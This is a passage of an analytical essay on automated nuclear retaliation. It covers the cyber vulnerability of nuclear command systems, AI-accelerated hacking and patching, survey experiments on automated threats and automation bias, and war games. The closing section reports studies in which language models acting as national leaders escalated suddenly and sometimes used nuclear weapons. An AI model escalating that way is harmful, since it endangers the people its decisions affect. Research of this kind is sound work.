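The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, says that six of the 12 systems it assessed for survivability passed, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Most of the failures came from weakness to cyber-attack. The higher pass rate suggests progress, but 12 systems are too few to be sure. Even if the true pass rate had stayed at 30 per cent, the chance of six or more passes would be about one in eight.

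If DOT&E reports fewer flaws in future, the cause could be better security or fewer staff to find them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office had lost many of its civilian staff after a reorganisation in May 2025, while it had 173 weapon programmes to oversee. Some of the remaining staff were covering programmes outside their expertise.

None of these pass rates estimates an attacker's chance of disabling a retaliation system. A weapon fails the test if a capable team could seriously disrupt its mission. An attacker planning a nuclear strike needs much more, because the cyber-attack has to work on the right day and defeat the backups too.

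The audits show that an owner's confidence is poor evidence of security. GAO met officials who were sure their untested systems were secure and who pointed to lists of installed protections. The owner of an automatic retaliation system could make the same mistake.

### What is public about nuclear command

American presidents have worried about hackers in nuclear command since 1983, when Ronald Reagan ordered a review after the release of *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a nuclear command computer. The review led to an official warning in 1984 that foreign countries were already using technology to exploit electronic systems (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023).

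Thirty years later, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied the problem for 18 months. Its 2013 study concluded that the United States "cannot be confident" that its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the board thought that protecting every military system was neither feasible nor affordable. It wanted the Pentagon to harden a smaller set, and its first and most expensive recommendation was to protect the nuclear deterrent.

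Federal News Network reports that a later task force of the same board advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default". That advice is hard to reconcile with a machine that combines data from many sensors and then orders a launch.

The most relevant tests are secret. U.S. law (10 U.S.C. § 499) requires military commanders to assess each year whether nuclear command could keep operating through a Russian or Chinese cyber-attack. The first assessment alarmed Congress enough that it demanded a plan and schedule for acting on the findings, according to Breaking Defense (2020). The public does not know whether the problems were in launch orders, warning data or something less important.

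DOT&E has also sponsored classified assessments of NC3, which are difficult to carry out. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for the 2023 financial year reports that NC3 is a complicated mixture of old and modernised systems, with too little spare capacity to run tests while it is operating. DOT&E was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems so that testers could attack the copy.

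The same report describes nine military commands as a group, including Strategic Command. At most of them the outer defences worked well, but defenders often could not stop an attacking team that had got inside. DOT&E considers it highly likely that a persistent enemy will get through any outer defence, given enough time. The results for each command are classified, so Strategic Command may have done better than the rest.

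The military also measures how reliably a launch order gets through. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes the official definition, which is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to "commit a nuclear weapon when directed". The figures are classified, but even a very high one would show only that the system meets the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, because the definition does not cover false orders.

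More is public about the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that builds and maintains American warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked whether the agency followed six basic practices for managing cyber-security, such as deciding who is responsible for which risks. The agency had not fully adopted any of them for its factory equipment, and it had no strategy for threats to the computers inside warheads or connected to them. GAO reported that by May 2023 the agency had not fully carried out any of its nine recommendations, but has since marked all nine as done. Management has improved, but nobody tested the improvement by trying to break into a warhead.

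### What the known incidents prove

The best-known attack on a nuclear facility used Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and experts widely believe that the United States and Israel made it. The plant's control computers had no connection to the internet, so somebody probably carried the software in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it. While the centrifuges were malfunctioning, the operators' screens showed normal readings.

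Stuxnet showed that attackers can reach equipment isolated from the internet and feed false readings to operators in the same building. That is a serious problem for any machine that relies on similar readings. A retaliation system would be harder to isolate than a centrifuge plant because it has to receive warning data and send out orders. GAO's auditors pointed out that radio and radar receivers are also possible ways into a weapon.

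Stuxnet is weaker evidence that an attacker could disable a nuclear deterrent. It took years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the plant. By one estimate it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Partial damage was useful to the attackers because they only wanted to delay Iran. Disabling one-ninth of an enemy's missiles before a nuclear strike would achieve very little, because the enemy could retaliate with the rest.

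In October 2010, launch crews at an air force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. A badly fitted circuit card caused the failure, and no hacker was involved. The Air Force said an aircraft could still have launched the missiles. The incident shows that one faulty part could cut crews off from a ninth of the country's land-based missiles, but it doesn't show that anyone could hack a launch system.

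The Wyoming fault also matters for detonation triggers. The crews lost contact with their missiles, not with the president, but a similar fault elsewhere could cause a machine to classify the leadership as dead. That would be dangerous if nuclear explosions had already happened.

Bruce Blair wrote in 2017 that the investigation after the outage found that hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, putting the missiles out of action for days or weeks. He also wrote that in the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door into the radio network that sends launch orders to submarines. An outsider might have used it to send a false order. The Navy responded by making crews confirm any order that arrived unexpectedly.

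Blair did not report that anyone had exploited either weakness, but they are the closest public evidence that an attacker could once have disabled American nuclear forces or triggered a launch. The Navy's remedy added a human check of the kind that an automatic system would remove.

Intruders have twice got into the networks of the nuclear weapons agency. In December 2020 the Department of Energy, which includes the agency, found malicious software that had arrived through a SolarWinds product. The American government blamed Russian intelligence. The department said the software had reached only business networks.

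In July 2025 intruders again got into the US National Nuclear Security Administration, this time through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for the early attacks that used the flaw. The Department of Energy, which oversees the agency, said the intrusion had affected very few of its systems, and press reports mentioned no known theft of classified information. The trade publication CSO later reported that a foreign group had also got into the agency's Kansas City plant, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. No public evidence shows that the group moved from the plant's office computers to its production equipment.

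The break-ins show that foreign governments keep trying to get into nuclear organisations and sometimes succeed. They are not evidence that a hacker could start or stop a launch, because these networks do not carry launch orders, but what the intruders learn there could help them later. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2013 that the Pentagon and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses" of information about how their systems were designed.

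### Why silence proves little

No public case shows that anyone has hacked a nuclear launch system. Schneider and her co-authors note that researchers have no large set of cases to study, and that any successful attack would probably be highly classified. The attacker and the victim would both have reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not have noticed the attack. Even officials may be unsure whether an event is an attack. The law that requires secret assessments of NC3 (FindLaw's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*) defines an "intrusion" separately from an "anomaly", which may be only a suspicious or abnormal event.

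Suppose an observer first thinks it 50 per cent likely that some government has broken into a rival's launch system, and assumes the public would hear about only one such case in ten. After hearing of none, the observer should lower the estimate to about 47 per cent.

The absence of any nuclear missile launch caused by a hack is more informative, since no government could easily hide one. Attackers have therefore either never tried to trigger a launch or have failed. But almost all of this experience comes from systems in which a person had to act before anything could launch, so it is a poor guide to how a fully automatic system would fare.

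### AI in attack and repair

AI has made this evidence go out of date faster. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure how much the model had improved at finding them. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

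A seven-month lead is short compared with the decades that nuclear equipment stays in service. By September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was citing an Anthropic report that governments and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber and military purposes. Wider access to such AI matters most for attacks meant to trigger a launch, because a third party can keep trying and AI reduces the skill each attempt requires.

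The same models can also repair software, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends largely on how quickly owners install the repairs. GAO's auditors noted that many weapons contain commercial software, and that announcing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. The figures below are invented and assume that AI shortens the time an attacker needs from 30 days to two. They also assume that AI speeds up repairs, but much less where every change needs long testing.

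| System with a publicly known flaw | Attack ready after | Repair installed after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network, before AI | 30 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Office network, with AI | 2 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| Nuclear system, before AI | 30 days | 180 days | 150 days |
| Nuclear system, with AI | 2 days | 170 days | 168 days |

Although both owners have the same tools, the office network becomes safer and the nuclear system becomes less safe. The nuclear owner would have to cut its repair time to 152 days to be as safe as before. If Epoch AI is right that the clearest gain is in exploiting flaws, attackers should benefit most from known flaws in systems that are updated slowly.

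This applies less to old software written specifically for nuclear command. An attacker's AI still needs a way into an isolated network, and only the owner is likely to have the code. The owner could have AI search the code for flaws in secret, using a virtual copy like the one DOT&E is paying for. The defender may then gain more than the attacker, unless the repair needs parts that are no longer made.

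AI could also help engineers to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Researchers in Australia did this in 2009 for seL4, the small core of an operating system, and it took years of expert work. AI systems that write computer-checked proofs should greatly reduce that work. This method would suit a short, fixed rule triggered by explosions and lost contact. It would be much harder to apply to a learned system that recognises missiles, because nobody can specify exactly what every missile looks like to a sensor. A proof would not protect either system from false sensor data.

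### Replacing analogue equipment

Since 2017, the United States has been replacing much of its old command equipment under a programme that, according to Schneider and her co-authors, includes more than $77 billion to move from analogue to digital systems. Until 2019, part of the network that carries orders to nuclear forces still stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The officer in charge argued that the system's age protected it, because nobody could hack a machine without an internet address. Stuxnet, which infected computers that were not connected to the internet, is a good reason to doubt this, although very old equipment does give a remote attacker fewer ways in.

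New equipment has security advantages. It can encrypt messages, check that nobody has altered them, reroute them if a link fails, and record unusual activity. Engineers can also build in protections from the start, which GAO found to be cheaper and easier than adding them later. But digital systems contain more software and usually have more connections. They may also use the same commercial parts in several places. The old network mixed different kinds of equipment, so a flaw in one part would often not exist in another.

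The years when new systems are replacing old ones may be the most dangerous. GAO's auditors warned that connecting a secure new system to an insecure old one puts the new one at risk, and DOT&E's testers find the current mix of old and new hard to assess. Strategic Command has asked for better plans for tightening control of NC3 as threats rise. DOT&E began a project on this in June 2025, with tests due in the 2026 financial year.

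Modernisation would also allow a more ambitious automatic system than Perimeter. The system Lowther and McGiffin propose would need the new digital network to match an attack to a scenario in time, so an intruder who could falsify data on that network might be able to choose which scenario the system selected.

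## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats and trust in machines

There is little historical evidence of whether foreign leaders would take even a perfectly secure automatic retaliation system seriously, because Perimeter was secret. Researchers have therefore surveyed people about how they would respond to a nuclear threat that a machine would carry out. Other experiments measure how readily people accept a computer's advice, which matters wherever a human is supposed to check the machine before a launch.

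### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain, all using the same invented crisis. The crisis is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Every respondent first read an ambiguous threat in which Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia and adds that Russia's radars and satellites could detect such an attack. He does not mention nuclear weapons.

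Respondents then read a version with an explicit threat. Putin says that at the first sign of such an attack, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one form of the threat, he would make the final decision himself. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's warning systems detected the attack. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated one the system was already on.

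The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and whether Britain should help cross it. They also asked how likely Russia was to use one by mistake if NATO held back. Members of the public each read only one of the explicit versions. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were too few to divide into groups.

In the first public survey, the researchers told respondents explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that statement from the second survey because a real system might have an override, and they used the softer wording for the MPs too.

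| Effect of automation, compared with Putin deciding | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up, with support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
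| Expected chance of accidental use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

Making the threat explicit also had a large effect. In the first survey, 35 per cent of people who read an ambiguous threat thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent of those who read an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation then made some people much more cautious. Of those who read the automated version, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide.

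The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They thought the automated threat no more likely to lead to a launch than the human one, but they were less willing to defy it. The small sample probably doesn't explain why automation didn't make the threat more believable to them. It was large enough to detect a difference of 3.6 points between the ambiguous and explicit threats under Putin's control, so it should have detected an effect as large as the public's. The softer wording doesn't explain it either, because the second public sample read the same wording and found the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, or believe in it more.

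The effect on the MPs' willingness to back down was real but small, at nine percentage points, or about ten of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale, average opposition to crossing the line rose by 0.39 points when Putin made an explicit threat that he would carry out himself, and by only another 0.18 when a machine would carry it out. About two-thirds of the total increase therefore came from the explicit threat, which required no automated system.

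Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs backed down from a threat they did not find more believable. The first is that MPs may have given the same best guess for both threats but felt less sure of it when a machine was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people unsure whether God exists should believe in him to avoid the risk of damnation. On this view, some MPs preferred the limited harm of abandoning Estonia to a risk of nuclear war that they could not estimate.

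That requires MPs to dislike uncertainty for its own sake. Someone who thinks the chance of a launch is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent should, on a simple calculation, treat it like a 40 per cent chance. MPs may also have expected the automated threat to lead to a worse war. The survey asked about the chance of at least one nuclear weapon being used. An MP could have given the same answer for both threats while fearing that a machine would be harder to stop after the first weapon was used.

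The second explanation is that MPs may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down in the face of an unprecedented automated threat than an ordinary nuclear one. If so, the effect might fade once automated threats became familiar.

### From aggression to retaliation

These results support Schelling's argument for binding oneself, and the scenario was a difficult test of it. Carrying out Putin's threat would have been very dangerous for Russia, and respondents knew that he had made nuclear threats over Ukraine without acting on them. Estonia also had a NATO guarantee, and Britain has nuclear weapons of its own.

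But the experiment tested a threat meant to protect an invasion. Automatic retaliation is supposed to prevent a nuclear attack on the country that owns the system, and automation could have a smaller or larger effect there. It could be smaller because people already find it fairly believable that a leader would answer a nuclear attack on his own country, so there is less doubt about his will for a machine to remove. But the machine can also fire after the leader is dead, which is its main advantage in that case. Respondents had no reason to consider this because Putin was alive and in control throughout the survey.

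The effects measured in the surveys are also much smaller than the one in the earlier model. There, automation raised the chance of retaliation from 0.60 to 0.95, well above the 0.70 needed to deter the frightened state. If automation added only the 12.3 percentage points found in the first public survey, the chance would reach about 0.72, barely enough to deter. If it added the 0.6 points found among MPs, the state would still attack.

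MPs put the chance of a launch at only 39 per cent, even though the scenario described a machine that was on and would fire at the first sign of an attack. If they had fully believed this, they should have put the chance close to 100 per cent. Perhaps they assumed that Putin could still intervene or that the machine might fail, or perhaps they doubted the intelligence reports. In any of these cases, a real government would find it even harder to convince an enemy, because it could not rely on the enemy's own intelligence agencies to confirm what its machine would do.

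Survey answers also do not show what people would do in a crisis. An MP filling in a questionnaire is not dealing with allies or troops under fire, and most MPs would not make the decision anyway. Their views still matter, because leaders pay attention to them and to the public's. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. But in November 2024, a few weeks after the MPs took part, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. A leader who has said that publicly may find it harder to back down than one who has only answered a survey.

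In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They report that the public's belief rose by over 13 points, probably in the second survey, since they mention more than 1,000 respondents. They also argue that an automated threat might be more believable from an autocratic government known not to trust its own military. This is plausible and fits Blair's explanation of why the Soviets turned to machines. But the experiment used only Russia, so it could not compare different kinds of government.

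### Why the same results are a warning

The most obvious danger is that automation helped an invader. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia in the first survey. They made the British public see Russia as more threatening and made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly. Automation added little to either effect, perhaps because people were already too alarmed to become much more so.

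Comparing the MPs' answers reveals a less obvious problem. A threat gives people a reason to obey only if obeying makes them safer.

| MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use | Putin decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| NATO holds back, and Russia fires by mistake | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Safety gained by holding back | 12.2 points | 10.9 points |

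By these estimates, Britain would still have faced a more than one in four chance of nuclear use if it had given in to either threat. Automation slightly reduced how much giving in lowered the risk, but the difference is too small to mean much. The first public survey shows the same pattern. Automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it did not. Someone who compared only these two risks would have had no more reason to give in to an automated threat than to one that left the decision to Putin.

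People may not have compared them. They may have answered the question about accidents with a longer period in mind, or found the machine more frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident can help the side making the threat, because the target may back down to end the crisis sooner. This would be an example of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance."

That may work against a government deciding whether to send aircraft to Estonia, because the government can choose to stay out. But it is a poor way to deter a nuclear attack, because a state that expects its rival's machine to launch by mistake has less to gain from holding back.

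Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that governments declare that they will penalize any state they find building such a system, for example with economic sanctions. They also want NATO to use war games to prepare a response to automated threats. They add that a target could state publicly that it will not back down, which might weaken the threat. But if the machine were real and had no override, both sides would then have given up their options for avoiding a war.

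### Measuring automation bias

No nuclear-armed government is known to have removed people from the launch decision completely, so how well people check a machine's advice also matters. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures in which parts of the aircraft were hidden, with either ten or seven seconds for each.

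In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer and participants could change theirs. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

People's willingness to follow the AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for those with a moderate score and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate what AI can do, while those who know more also know its limits.

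The 16 per cent is less certain than the other figures because it comes from a curve fitted to very few people. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on an index where the highest was about 0.9, and only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Many participants also had good reason to take advice and change their answers, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

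In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked more directly at mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

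Those percentages include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Testing also mattered more to the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when it had not. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

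Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, and AI had changed a lot by then. The cadets also knew more about AI and did better in practice, getting 77 per cent of their answers right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it is reliable. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the analysis includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer. The figures for following wrong advice may likewise be too low, since they would include people whose first answer was already wrong.

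### What this means for a human check

The earlier example of an intruder feeding false data to warning software assumed that an officer would accept one false warning in ten, so that one attempt in 1,000 led to a launch. That figure would be about one in 550 if officers were as easily misled as the civilians in the aircraft task, and about one in 1,200 if they were like the cadets. With a machine acting alone, one attempt in 100 would lead to a launch, so even officers as easily misled as the civilians would make a launch much less likely.

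This comparison probably overstates how well the human check would work. Participants could look at the aircraft, but an officer reading a missile warning may see only the software's conclusion. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Petrov was suspicious in 1983 partly because his satellite system was new. An officer whose AI had been right for twenty years would have less reason to doubt a false warning.

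Too little trust in machines is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its reading. Officers who dismissed a true missile warning could undermine launch on warning, and officers who accepted a false one could start a war. Training has to guard against both errors, and the West Point results suggest that reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

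None of these participants made a nuclear decision. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop that came closer, using a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Its participants included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Such a workshop can help researchers see where human and machine errors might reinforce each other, but measuring how often that happens would take a controlled experiment in which only some participants received AI advice.

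People's habits may also change as they use AI more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as knowledge and experience grow. If the curve Horowitz and Kahn found is right, experience could at first make matters worse, because people who had distrusted AI would learn just enough to rely on it too much. Far more people use AI now than when the public took the aircraft test in 2022, so the average person may now be at a different point on the curve.

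### What experts expect

For *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers about new technologies, including AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons. They concluded that these technologies increase nuclear risk and destabilise deterrence but may also create opportunities for disarmament. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority of the 85 experts thought that technologies such as AI made inadvertent escalation more likely.

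Accounts of the survey's size differ. *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, a summary of a 2020 presentation by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, puts the number of experts at 427. The researchers' 2020 commentary for the European Leadership Network puts it at 400. The larger numbers may refer to the people the researchers invited. If so, only about one in five replied, and those most worried about the subject may have been the most likely to reply.

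The experts ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive technology, followed by cyber, with AI lower. They put hypersonic weapons first mainly because the missiles leave so little time to interpret a warning and respond. Lowther and McGiffin want an automatic system for the same reason, but the experts mostly expected AI to make escalation more likely.

Jaeck (2021), in *Assessing Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the questionnaire to find out whether experts outside the West held different views. Only 11 of the 145 people she invited took part, and two of those were Western. The participants generally expected AI in nuclear weapon systems to increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, although four were neutral because they thought it too early to tell. One Chinese expert worried that an enemy could feed the systems misleading information.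 NTI's more recent *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* drew on interviews with 32 experts and again identified new pathways to nuclear escalation as a risk.

These surveys are weak evidence about automatic retaliation because they asked about AI or new technology in general. An expert who fears AI in conventional weapons could give the same answer as one who fears a machine with launch authority. The experts also had no more experience of such a machine than anyone else. But one of Jaeck's respondents observed that some countries think heightened risk makes their deterrence more credible, which bears on the British results. A government that believes this may see the danger of an accidental launch as an advantage and have less reason to make its system safe.

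## War games with people and with language models

War games put players in charge of a government during a crisis, usually for hours and with colleagues who disagree, whereas survey respondents give their opinion of a threat that somebody else has made. One large game is directly relevant to automatic retaliation because some of its players learned that an enemy could hack their nuclear forces and had to decide how to respond.

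### A crisis with a hackable arsenal

Schneider and colleagues ran the game with 580 people in 115 teams, at institutions including MIT and the Naval War College and in countries including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, "Other State", over a border region. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in the region, declares that it now rules there, and says it will use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep the region. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, and the players then filled in surveys.

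The researchers varied only what the teams knew about hacking. Some teams had an exploit that would probably work against Other State's NC3 and stop it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that Other State had the same kind of exploit against them, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. The researchers randomly assigned each team the exploit, the weakness, both or neither.

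| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used its exploit, first crisis | Used its exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, nine of 97 teams did, and all nine had an exploit. About half the teams had one, so if having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half would be roughly one in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much less reliable, because it depends on two or three teams.

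In the game, about 60 per cent of players whose team had only the weakness said in the first crisis that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the second. One player mentioned doubts about whether the team's deterrent was real. Much earlier writing on hacking and nuclear weapons had predicted instead that a government afraid of losing the ability to launch would fire while it still could. The players' answers are reassuring about panicked first strikes but less so about deterrence, since a government that doubts its own weapons will find it hard to stand up to a confident enemy.

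The teams with an exploit were confident. Their handouts described the exploit in almost the same uncertain language as the weakness, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the weakness. A little over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. In that crisis, 43 teams described campaigns against Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included hacking, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

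This overconfidence matters for automatic retaliation because an attacker acts on how likely it thinks it is to disable the system, even if it is wrong. An enemy that overrated its own hackers could therefore attack a country whose system was very secure. Better security would deter that enemy only if the enemy learned of it.

### Delegation as an answer to hacking

The vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, but some of them gave up control of their weapons. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to predelegation or automation to cancel out the weakness. They give no number, but they quote four plans:

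- One team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, to show Other State that striking first would get it killed too.
- Another would protect its NC3 by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level".
- A third would cut off NC3 and announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.
- The fourth, during the milder first crisis, would separate part of its forces from NC3 and let lower-level commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on NC3 itself. It planned to tell Other State.

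Some of these phrases could describe either a machine or an officer acting alone. Schneider was clearer in a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, republished by the Hoover Institution, where she wrote that vulnerable teams often predelegated authority and "in some cases" relied on automation or artificial intelligence to launch on warning. Predelegation therefore seems to have been the more common response, as it was for American presidents during the Cold War.

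Without a count of how many teams delegated, it is hard to say how strongly the weakness pushed teams towards delegation, because teams without it may have delegated too. The best evidence is the players' stated reasons. One wrote that the weakness "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command", and also a return to analogue equipment.

A government that automates retaliation because it fears hackers still has to keep hackers out of the automated system. A system that launches on warning needs data from satellites and radars, software to interpret the data, and a link to the missiles. An intruder who could block a president's order through that network might also be able to block the machine's order or send the machine a false warning. If the government knew how to protect the automated system from intruders, it could use the same methods to protect the command system it already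 had.

An advocate could answer that one small machine is easier to defend than a network of hundreds of systems. That is a good argument if the machine is isolated and has its own instruments for detecting nuclear explosions, but not if it has to collect warning data from around the world. Predelegation to people avoids more of the problem, since an officer who already has authority and the launch codes does not need a message from the capital. But it helps only if the hack blocks orders, not if it disables the missiles.

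The fourth team's plan is the most dangerous because it makes hacking a trigger condition. Its commanders would have to distinguish a successful hack from an equipment failure like the one that cut off communication with 50 American missiles in 2010. A third country could start a nuclear war by breaking in, without faking a missile attack.

The plan looks even worse given what other teams did. Of the teams that had only an exploit, 82 per cent used it in the second crisis, and many players considered this covert and less escalatory. If such a team had faced the fourth team, it might have hacked the fourth team's NC3 to prevent a nuclear war and so triggered the retaliation order. Announcing the order in advance might have prevented the hack, but only if the hacking team believed the announcement and expected to be identified.

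### Limits of the game

Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave teams an unusually powerful cyber-weapon. They say such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a very centralised NC3 with few backups. Schneider later identified this kind of network as an incentive for deliberate escalation in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. Even a severe weakness did not drive teams to strike first, so a milder one probably would not either. But players with a less reliable exploit might have been less aggressive, and players with a smaller weakness might have seen less need to delegate.

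The teams also made only one plan for each crisis, with no live opponent to respond to it. The game can therefore show that people consider automatic retaliation a useful signal, but not whether the signal would deter anyone. No team faced a false alarm while its delegation order was in force. Schneider's next series, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, gave players two moves and varied the structure of the early-warning network and the cyber weaknesses of the nuclear forces.

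Most players were not specialists. About 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise and 15 per cent cyber expertise, while 18 per cent were students or new to their careers. Experts would not necessarily have been more careful. Six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, compared with three of the other 49, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

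The players worked in groups, which may have made the results more peaceful than a real crisis would be. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons. An American president's advisers have no such power. An automatic system would also lack this check, except for any discussion before somebody switched it on.

People pay closer attention in war games than in surveys. In a test of whether they understood the scenario, 97.5 per cent of players in an online version of the game answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same scenario in a survey. The game is good evidence that intelligent people, after some thought, can persuade themselves to automate retaliation because they fear hackers, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a government would do so. The games ended before ChatGPT made AI familiar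 to the public in late 2022, and players today might trust a machine more or less than these players did.

### Language models as leaders

Researchers have also replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An influential early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

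Those models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. The models acted as leaders of two nuclear-armed countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

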